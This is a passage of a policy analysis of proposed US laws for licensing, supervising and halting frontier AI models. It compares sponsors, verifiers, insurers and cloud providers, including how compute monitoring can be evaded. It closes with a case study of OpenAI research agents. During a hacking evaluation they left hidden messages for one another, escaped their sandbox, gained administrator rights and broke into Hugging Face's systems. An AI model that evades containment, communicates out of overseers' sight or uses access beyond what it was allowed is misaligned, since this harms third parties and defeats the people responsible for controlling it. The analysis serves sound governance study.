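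New York's office is part of a regulator. The AI version of FINRA would start as an inspector. Once models had to pass its tests, it would do part of a regulator's job, under a federal agency. It still wouldn't be a sponsor, because it would judge the model without promising to answer for the developer. Thomas's version would also supervise the company, but that wouldn't make it a sponsor either, since FINRA supervises brokers without covering their customers' losses.

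A compulsory insurer would be a sponsor, because the developer couldn't operate without a policy, and a guarantor, because it would have to pay claims up to the policy's limit. It could also close the developer down by cancelling the policy, a power that none of the state laws gives to a private checker. It might cancel because of a serious fault in a model, or because hurricane claims had used up the insurer's capital. A law that made insurance compulsory would need to specify how much notice the insurer must give, and who would decide whether the developer could keep running its models while it looked for another policy.

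## Bills that would give Washington power to license or stop frontier models

The verifiers in California and Connecticut can criticise a developer but can't stop its models. Several bills in Congress would give a federal official or a judge the power to stop them, and one would also require developers to get approval before deploying an advanced system. None had become law by early December 2026.

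### How the 2023 proposals have changed

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again among the technology leaders who wanted more government oversight than President Trump did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, though that oversight would not necessarily include licensing.

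Markus Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious from the start. Their 2023 paper reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and otherwise relied on standards, registration and reporting. *From Principles to Rules*, which Anderljung co-wrote with Jonas Schuett and others in 2024, recommends an approach that depends more on good supervisors than on permits. Governments would start with broad safety principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write detailed rules as officials learn more.

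### A ban, a pause and then approval

The strictest bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a way of reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting round a shutdown command.

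An individual who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably a forced dissolution. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

These penalties make the definition of superintelligence important. The sponsors' summary includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in 2026 meet that description, in which case the bill would ban them rather than license them. The summary's alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much narrower. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities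 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to switch the system off.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has no general requirement for approval before release. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and would give bigger companies more duties. All covered developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

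A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has. It can't develop or run a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its owners and contacts. This is registration rather than a licence, because no official judges whether the company is fit to do the work. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, which over a year comes to about 1 per cent of the average annual AI spending of a company that just meets the $1 billion threshold.

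Under the bill, the Commerce Department licenses verifiers, and each "very large" developer must hire one. A developer is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier can see the developer's records, staff and systems, and it also checks models that only the developer's own employees use. At least every six months, it reports to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it hard for the developer to soften a bad report. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough.

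The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If two models carry the same small risk of helping somebody release a virus, one that speeds up cancer research could pass while one that designs slot games fails. This makes some sense, but a general-purpose model might do both, and its developer will probably describe the benefits generously.

A verifier that gets this wrong could lose its licence, but it would rarely have to pay victims. The bill protects it from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove that by "clear and convincing evidence". This protection may be the only way to attract verifiers, since a single claim could bankrupt one. But it also leaves the verifier with much less at stake than the public.

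### What happens when the Secretary stops a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the most urgent cases, the process would run like this:

- The secretary serves a provisional order on the developer without a hearing, and it takes effect at once.
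- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing.
- Within 30 days of that request, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide, with the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
- After 45 days at most, the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

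The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the government doesn't have to convince the judge that it was right about the danger.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on claims that the law itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A complaint like ABC's, that officials were punishing a company for its speech, might not qualify. A secretary could therefore stop a model for 44 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. By comparison, the export controls on Fable 5 in June lasted only 18 days.

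The bill contains other checks. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days, and the secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the expert who would advise on these decisions, a new under secretary for AI security, owes the job to the secretary, who can overrule the advice. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or two would be a simple improvement.

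### Tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much shorter bill in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would create a programme of standardised and classified tests in the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket, developers would have to give the department a system's code, training data, weights and details of its training on request.

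The text introduced in the U.S. Senate forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer has to take part in the tests but doesn't have to pass them. If the department found that a model could design a biological weapon, this rule wouldn't stop a developer that had cooperated fully from releasing it. Officials would still learn about the danger from the tests, and they could try to use another power or ask Congress for one.

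### A judge before the stop

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an early, private draft of Anthropic's bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

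Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic had recently lost the use of two models because of a letter alone, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval first, but any developer that officials disliked would have the same interest.

In the cable car example, an inspector who found a frayed strand on a Friday had to wait for the court to sit on Monday. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, so a halt would not always have to wait that long. Officials would still have to assemble their evidence before acting, and some of it might be secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could act first and provide the full evidence later.

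### The four designs side by side

| | Sanders and Casar | FRONTIER Act, July text | Hawley and Blumenthal | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone for the ban, and developers of advanced systems for the pause and approvals | Developers training models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers of systems trained above 10^26 operations | In Anthropic's June framework, companies that train very large models and have AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year |
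| What needs permission | Deploying an advanced system | Acting as a verifier. Large developers only register | Nothing, but deployment is unlawful for a developer that won't take part in tests | Nothing. Evaluators only register |
| Test | The new agency's safety rules | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk. A stop needs an imminent catastrophic risk | Whether the developer cooperated | For a halt, a danger in the near future that could cause over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt |
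| Who can stop a model | The new agency | The commerce secretary | Nobody, if the developer has cooperated | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What a court must find | The sponsors' summary gives no court test | To overturn a final order, that it was arbitrary or unlawful | For a fine, that the developer broke its duties | Presumably that the risk meets the test above |
| Penalties for individuals | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilfully breaking an emergency order | Fines for any "person", a word that normally includes companies | Baker Botts describes none |

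The prison terms in the FRONTIER Act apply only once the secretary has issued an order, so an executive who approved a reckless training run the week before would not face them. Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce a bill that would go further, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring.

### ControlAI's three licences

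The most complete licensing scheme outside Congress is in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It proposes that each country set up a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. If a developer wanted to train a large model in a rented data centre, it would need a training licence before it started, and the data centre's owner would need a compute licence. If another company then wanted to turn the model into an agent that works for days without supervision, it would need an application licence because it would be adding major new capabilities.

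The regulator would limit how generally capable models could become. The plan would also prohibit systems that can break out of their environment, and the use of AI to improve AI. In principle, the regulator could stop a project by refusing or withdrawing any of the three licences. A developer that disagreed would have to challenge the decision under its own country's law, and penalties for individuals would also depend on that law.

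This scheme covers far more than the American bills do. The training licence applies before a developer can use the model internally, and the data centre's owner can refuse to run an unlicensed project. But the regulator has to decide whether to license a model before it exists, based on predictions of its capabilities. Application licences could also involve thousands of companies, whereas American officials would have only five to ten frontier developers to watch.

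### The case for officials with discretion

Peter Wills of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* for giving officials wide discretion over frontier developers. The best reason is that nobody can list in advance everything an inspector should look for. When OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, they could not have learned from any checklist that it would lead to the break-in at Hugging Face. A supervisor who could ask for any record might have investigated the traffic, especially after seeing something similar at another developer.

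The FRONTIER Act provides some of this, since the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and see the evidence behind a verifier's report. But a private verifier would do most of the inspecting, and the department would have the same difficulty as the FAA if its own staff couldn't tell when the verifier had missed something. A public supervisor needs staff who have seen first-hand how several developers work, and reading reports is a poor substitute for that.

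The main objection is that an official with discretion can misuse it. The president can dismiss agency heads, and officials gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern when they restricted its models. A supervisor might also be lenient with a developer whose AI the government depends on.

A law could set a higher bar for halting a model than for inspecting its developer. Officials could have very broad access to the developer's records and staff, since a mistake there mostly wastes time, but would need a written finding and prompt review by a judge before halting a model. This would make the most damaging decisions the hardest to take for a bad reason. A supervisor could still harass a company with endless requests, so the developer should be able to appeal against those too.

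### Whether licences protect the companies that already have them

Tom Wheeler, the former broadcasting regulator who wrote the Brookings essay against licensing AI, warns that licences protect incumbents. An established developer already has lawyers, safety staff and contacts in Washington, while a newcomer must acquire all of these before it can sell anything. Sam Altman's 2023 request for licensing made people suspicious because his company, OpenAI, was already ahead.

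Compliance costs can favour big companies. If meeting the rules costs $30 million a year whatever a developer's size, that is less than 1 per cent of annual AI spending for a company that spends $3.3 billion, but 30 per cent for one that spends $100 million. The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act address this fairly well. A company at the smaller end would have to publish reports on its models but wouldn't need a licensed verifier or even a yearly audit.

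Broadcasting is also an imperfect comparison because radio stations interfere with one another, so the government had to limit their number. An AI regulator has no such reason to limit the number of developers. The law could forbid it to consider whether the market needs another company, which China's press authority considers when someone wants to start a newspaper.

Wheeler's objection is stronger against a pause. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies that have already deployed powerful models could presumably keep selling them, while a newcomer couldn't train a better one. The sponsors might reply that avoiding a catastrophe matters more, and that a pause also stops the leaders from getting further ahead. That reply is reasonable if the pause is short, but the sponsors want it to last until a new federal department is running, which could take years.

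The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the thresholds that exempt smaller companies, but not lower them. This protects those companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But training methods are becoming more efficient, and if somebody could build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the act.

### A stop power that nobody can use

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same threshold for stopping a model: a danger to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come from one of a few causes, such as a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed did that much damage. Someone who wants a usable stop power could fairly object that this one might have gone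 unused throughout 2026, even while AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers.

A defender can reply that the test concerns what a model might do, so officials can act before it causes $1 billion of damage. The power is also meant for emergencies, and letting officials stop a model over a small danger would give them an excuse to stop almost any model.

But the FRONTIER Act's wording leaves a lot of room for argument. It requires a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving a figure. Suppose officials think there is a 1 per cent chance that a model will help someone carry out a $50 billion cyber attack this month. The possible damage is 50 times the threshold, but the expected damage is only $500 million, and the developer's lawyers would say that a 1 per cent risk isn't material. The damage must also come from a single incident, which the act doesn't define. If a model's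 agents cost 2,000 firms $1 million each, that could count as one incident with $2 billion of damage or as 2,000 incidents that each fall far below the threshold.

Combined with another part of the act, the threshold might leave the government facing stricter limits when the danger was greatest. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would usefully protect against improvised controls, but it covers only that reason. An official who stopped a model over a lesser danger, or over fears about foreign spies, could argue that older laws still applied. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model.

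The July text also provides few options short of an emergency stop when a report is bad. If a verifier finds a serious fault, the developer must answer on time and publish a redacted version of the report, but the act doesn't clearly let anyone order a repair. Adding smaller powers, each with a lower threshold, would probably be better than lowering the threshold for a complete stop. These could include delaying a release for two weeks or cutting off a model's internet access. The FAA used a power of this kind when it stopped Boeing from issuing its own certificates.

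### After the November elections

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control in January. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These results help anyone who wants a law, but Trump can still veto one. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need four Republicans just to end debate on most bills.

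Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through before then. In September he had told a conference that the FRONTIER Act might get a hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

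Trahan has been rewriting the act without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would keep stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build better ones. Obernolte hadn't agreed to these changes. If he doesn't, Trahan could probably still get the bill through a Democratic House, but she would lose the Republican best placed to win Senate votes or Trump's signature.

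The other bills are further from becoming law. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day they introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action since. The Sanders and Casar bill was also still in committee after the election, when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the same ban and pause. A Democratic Congress has improved its chances, but the president opposes much milder oversight and is very unlikely to sign it.

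Democrats also have to decide which committee would handle such bills. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, didn't rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December.

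## How the cases compare and who could sponsor an AI developer

The bills in Congress do not settle whether a frontier developer should have a sponsor as well as a regulator. Other industries have tried several combinations. In this table, the "checker" is whoever examines the licence holder most closely, and "presumably" marks an inference.

| Licence holder | Who admits it | Who vouches | Who supervises | Who can stop it | Who pays for harm | Who pays the checker |
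|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese newspaper | Press authority | Sponsoring and supervising units | Both units and the press authority | Press authority, or the sponsor by replacing the editors | The paper, or the sponsor if the paper is one of its departments | The state |
| Chinese chatbot | Internet regulator | Nobody | Internet regulator and large platforms | Internet regulator | The provider, presumably | The state, presumably |
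| British kitchen fitter who arranges loans | A principal | The principal | The principal, under the FCA | The principal or the FCA | The principal for agreed business, then a compensation scheme | Often the fitter |
| Company with a main London listing | FCA | An investment bank or adviser | FCA | FCA | The company, as its sponsor gives investors no guarantee | The company |
| British bank | PRA and FCA | The bank, for its managers | PRA and FCA | PRA and FCA | The bank | Regulated firms, through a levy |
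| Seabed miner | International Seabed Authority | A state | The state and the Authority | The Authority, or the state by withdrawing | The company, then the state if its carelessness caused the harm | The state, for its own officials |
| American reactor | NRC | The employer, for its operators | NRC | NRC or the operator | The operator up to a legal limit, then a compensation system | The operator, through fees |
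| American airliner | FAA | The manufacturer's employees, on the FAA's behalf | FAA | FAA | The manufacturer, presumably | The manufacturer |
| British slot game | Gambling Commission, for the studio | A test house, for each game | The Commission, with yearly audits by a test house | The Commission or the studio | The studio, presumably | The studio |
| American stockbroker | FINRA | Nobody | FINRA, under the SEC | FINRA, subject to the SEC | The broker, presumably | All brokers, through fees |
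| American frontier developer, December 2026 | Administration officials | Nobody until the new auditors start | The company's own teams | Commerce Department | Whoever a court finds liable | The company |

### What a sponsor adds

Sponsors were most useful where they had something the regulator lacked. British principals have staff to watch their representatives and money to pay customers' claims. Boeing's engineers knew more about the 737 MAX than the FAA's did, and test houses have the equipment to play a slot game a million times. The engineers and test houses supply knowledge but don't guarantee compensation for victims, and Boeing's knowledge was of little use to the FAA when Boeing didn't share it.

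A Chinese newspaper's sponsor mostly serves to control it, as the arts academy did when it replaced the editors of the magazine Yanhuang Chunqiu. An AI developer's sponsor would have much the same role if it could only appoint and dismiss people.

In some cases, one overseer relied on another to find problems. The FAA relied on Boeing's representatives, the Seabed Authority relies on sponsoring states that may not have suitable laws yet, and TSB's board relied on a chain of assurances that began with its supplier's subcontractors.

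Adding a second overseer can make the public less safe, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one inspector misses 30 per cent of serious faults. If a second inspector is just as careful and works independently, both miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 60 per cent, both miss 36 per cent, which is more than one inspector would have missed alone. Two inspectors who read the same summary from the developer will also tend to miss the same faults, however hard they work.

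A regulator can also know about a problem and hesitate to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which worried the Swiss regulator for years. The regulator used many of its powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A second body with the power to stop a licence holder might have helped, provided it didn't have the same reasons to hesitate.

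Who pays the checker, shown in the last column of the table, matters less than who chooses it. A reactor's owner pays the NRC but cannot choose a different regulator, whereas companies that list shares and studios that make slot games can choose among several checkers.

### Six possible sponsors

Kraakman's four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable are a good test of who could sponsor a frontier developer. The first is that penalties on the wrongdoer alone are too weak, which is probably true for catastrophes. The other three concern the candidate's own incentives to prevent harm, its ability to do so even if the developer resists or could go elsewhere, and the cost of making it look for wrongdoing. Tuch adds that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than liability for the company and its managers. A sponsor may therefore add little for everyday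 harm that a rich developer can pay for.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles, summarised in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006). A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone stays close enough to a client to influence the client's behaviour.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | What it would pay for |
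|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Who rents its chips, how many and for how long, and perhaps what kind of work they do | Anything on its machines | Nothing, unless the law makes it liable |
| Parent or major investor | Plans, budgets and perhaps board papers | Anything, if it can replace the chief executive | Claims it has guaranteed |
| Insurer | Whatever it asks for before selling a policy | The whole business, by cancelling a compulsory policy | Claims up to the policy's limit |
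| Verifier | The records, staff and models that a law or contract opens to it | A release that needs its certificate | Very little |
| Ministry | Whatever its officials can demand | Whatever the law allows, and often more through informal pressure | Whatever the government agrees to cover |
| State | The same, through its regulator | Any work on its territory | Potentially very large losses, if it accepts liability |

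Published research deals mainly with the cloud provider. Judgements about the other five are mostly inferences from how similar bodies have behaved elsewhere.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers, which own data centres and sell time on their chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these providers should protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, check what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Banks similarly keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering.

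A provider can estimate a customer's computing from its own bills. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the developer uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the total is:

30,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

That is just above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer might have split the computing among several projects, so this doesn't prove that it trained a model that large. But if the developer had told the government that its largest training run used 10^25 operations, the provider would have good reason to ask about the rest.

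It is harder to tell what the customer did with the chips. Providers don't look at customers' code or data without permission, except when the law compels them or their machines need repair. But they can measure power use and traffic between chips, which differ between training a model and running one. In one study, a program used these measurements to classify AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy.

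Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 per cent error rate may still be too high. If ten of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were undeclared frontier training runs, a program that misclassified 5 per cent of each group would flag nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. The provider would need to question customers before reporting anyone.

Customers may also disguise their work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested monitoring programs against deliberate evasion. In June 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* presented a program that its authors consider the most robust so far.

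The provider couldn't tell whether a developer had run a particular safety test. Some newer chips might eventually let the developer prove that it had without revealing its code, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use.

### Why a cloud provider makes a better bouncer than sponsor

If one provider refuses a developer, the developer can go to another or split the work among several. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new methods could let scattered groups of chips train one frontier model. Each site could be too small for inspectors to notice from its heat or power use, so they would have to monitor network traffic and visit sites. Developers still prefer large clusters, which are too big to hide.

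To prevent developers from shopping around, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to refuse large amounts of computing to customers they haven't verified, and having regulators inspect the providers' records. Within one country, this would largely meet Kraakman's condition about wrongdoers' alternatives, but it wouldn't help if a developer moved to a country without the rule.

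The provider may not want to act, either. A frontier developer is a very large customer, and providers often have close partnerships with developers, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Google also builds its own frontier models. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties when a company uses its own data centres, but Google would then be vouching for itself. Google could also cut off Anthropic, a competitor, and give safety as the reason. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed duties to police business partners can create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

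The law also has to avoid punishing providers for monitoring their customers. Zittrain describes two American cases from the 1990s about users' defamatory posts. CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed that it couldn't screen what users uploaded. Prodigy did screen posts, so a court held it more responsible for them. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision, which had given companies a reason not to screen. A cloud provider should therefore be liable for failing to keep records or report what it finds, rather than for everything its customers do.

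After training, the provider sees even less of what matters. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring customers' use of models on the necessary scale would be legal or profitable. It also questions whether someone using a model to look for software flaws would always need enough computing to stand out.

The cloud provider therefore seems best suited to enforcing licences. It could refuse large training runs by unlicensed developers and cut off computing access for a developer whose licence the regulator had suspended, but it knows too little about its customers' models to vouch for them.

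### Owners, insurers, verifiers and governments

*A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) points out that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they can prevent. A developer's owner, however, benefits if the developer cuts corners and releases a model early. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 could be worth up to $517 billion. Investors know that a company with commitments like these needs revenue soon.

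A major investor could often stop a dangerous project, but an investor that expects to profit from the project is an unreliable judge of whether to stop it. A parent company is more useful as a guarantor. Google's parent, Alphabet, could pay a much larger claim than a small subsidiary could. OpenAI and Anthropic have many investors, and few of them would willingly accept liability for the whole company.

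An insurer has a better reason to look for danger, at least up to its policy's limit. It does less well on Kraakman's cost condition, because it would need to hire experts to judge the risk.

A verifier could know the most about a developer's daily work, but it usually has little to lose if it is wrong. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira argue that the authorities should treat a company more leniently for using outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent. Under that rule, a developer would get no leniency for a certificate from a verifier that kept its work secret and could not be sued.

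A ministry could stop a developer more easily than any private body could, but it might also want the developer to win contracts abroad or build weapons. It would then be a patron, like a Chinese newspaper's supervising unit, and might act more readily when the developer displeased the government than when it endangered the public.

A state is the only candidate that could pay for the damage from a very large disaster. It could also keep up with the work of supervision, since Belfield expects only a few companies to do frontier training runs, each of them once or twice a year. He suggests that developers notify the government before each run and share the results of their safety tests. But a state can require both as a regulator. It needs to be a sponsor only when it vouches for its developers to other countries, and no other country could make the United States do that.

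None of the six candidates meets all of Kraakman's conditions. The most promising sponsor would probably combine two of the candidates, a verifier and an insurer. The regulator would appoint the verifier, a levy on developers would pay for it, and the insurer would cover part of any claim.

### Four ways to divide the work

A state could use such a sponsor, a regulator or both:

- **Regulator alone.** The regulator licenses the developer, inspects it and can stop its work.
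- **Sponsor alone.** The developer can't operate without a sponsor, which keeps staff on site and can stop the work. The state approves sponsors but doesn't inspect developers.
- **Both, with separate duties.** The sponsor watches the daily work, while the regulator does its own inspections and controls the licence. Either can order a stop.
- **Both, with accountable managers.** Named people inside the developer also answer for its tests, its security and its decisions to restart work.

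### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a good test of these designs because the company published an unusually detailed timeline. OpenAI's technical report describes a routine evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They worked in a sandbox and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. They weren't supposed to reach the internet, but they could get software packages from an internal store.

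Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to find the answer, and some inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
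|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | During training, left notes for one another in the package store, then used the store to reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 and 27 June | During ExploitGym, gained administrator rights over the store | Traced an alert to the evaluation. On-call staff advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the run |
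| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the store, which went down | Found the break-in, rebuilt the store and blocked the known routes. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 to 10 July | Reached the internet again, built a new message board and shared 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Had not yet recognised what was happening |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories | Had not yet recognised what was happening |
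| 16 and 17 July | | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, asked it whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 19 and 20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

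Damage doesn't seem to have been the agents' aim. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, said the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. In other words, the sandbox was too weak, and the models also tried to break out of it.

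Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) finds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this can't be verified by repeating the events of July.

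OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. A regulator that appointed a verifier could choose the dates itself.

### The same weeks under each design

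OpenAI's own staff took the decisions about the run. The table and the paragraphs after it are inferences about who would have shared those decisions under each design:

| Design | Who must know about the early signs | Who can stop the run | Who must agree to the restart | Who pays Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | OpenAI, and the regulator if developers must report near misses | OpenAI or the regulator | OpenAI, unless the regulator ordered the stop | OpenAI |
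| Sponsor alone | OpenAI and the sponsor | OpenAI or the sponsor | OpenAI and the sponsor | OpenAI, and the sponsor for its share |
| Both, with separate duties | OpenAI, the sponsor and the regulator | Any of the three | OpenAI and the sponsor, after the regulator has had time to object | OpenAI, and the sponsor for its share |
| Both, with accountable managers | The same three, and a named manager | Any of the three, or the manager | The same, with the manager's written reasons | OpenAI, and the sponsor for its share |

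In late May, the agents had got onto the internet but had done little or no harm. A law that covered only serious incidents would probably not have made OpenAI report this, so a regulator on its own might have heard nothing. A sponsor with staff on site would have had a better chance of noticing, but it might still have treated the episode as a minor fault in a training run, as OpenAI apparently did. With both a sponsor and a regulator, and a rule about near misses, the regulator might also have recognised the pattern from another developer. At this point nobody would have owed Hugging Face much, if anything, so the chance of a future bill would have been the sponsor's only financial reason to act.

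Saturday 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which happened two weeks later. Responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The decision whether to stop the run fell to on-call staff. Like the court in the cable car example, a regulator that worked office hours would have been no help before Monday. A sponsor on site could have stopped the run that day and would have had no commercial reason to keep it going.

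If both bodies had received the alert, each might have assumed that the other was dealing with it. An accountable manager would have made this less likely, because one person would have had to decide and give written reasons. The manager might still have let the agents continue, but it is harder to write "these agents have found a way into the network and may carry on" than to advise a colleague that there is no need to stop.

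The restart on 7 July was the easiest point at which to refuse permission, since the evaluations were already off. OpenAI's engineers had blocked the routes they knew about, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't grasped the importance of the agents' message board. OpenAI could have restarted without asking anyone under the first design, but would have needed the sponsor's agreement under the other three. The sponsor could have asked why hundreds of test runs had been exchanging messages. It might not have found the store's next flaw, which nobody knew about, but it could still have insisted on running the tests without any connection to the store, or for one day under close watch.

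The break-in began on 11 July, another Saturday. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several of its clusters. People had so little time to respond that all four designs would probably have failed at this stage without an automatic shut-off. OpenAI now plans one that ends an evaluation if the staff it alerts don't respond quickly.

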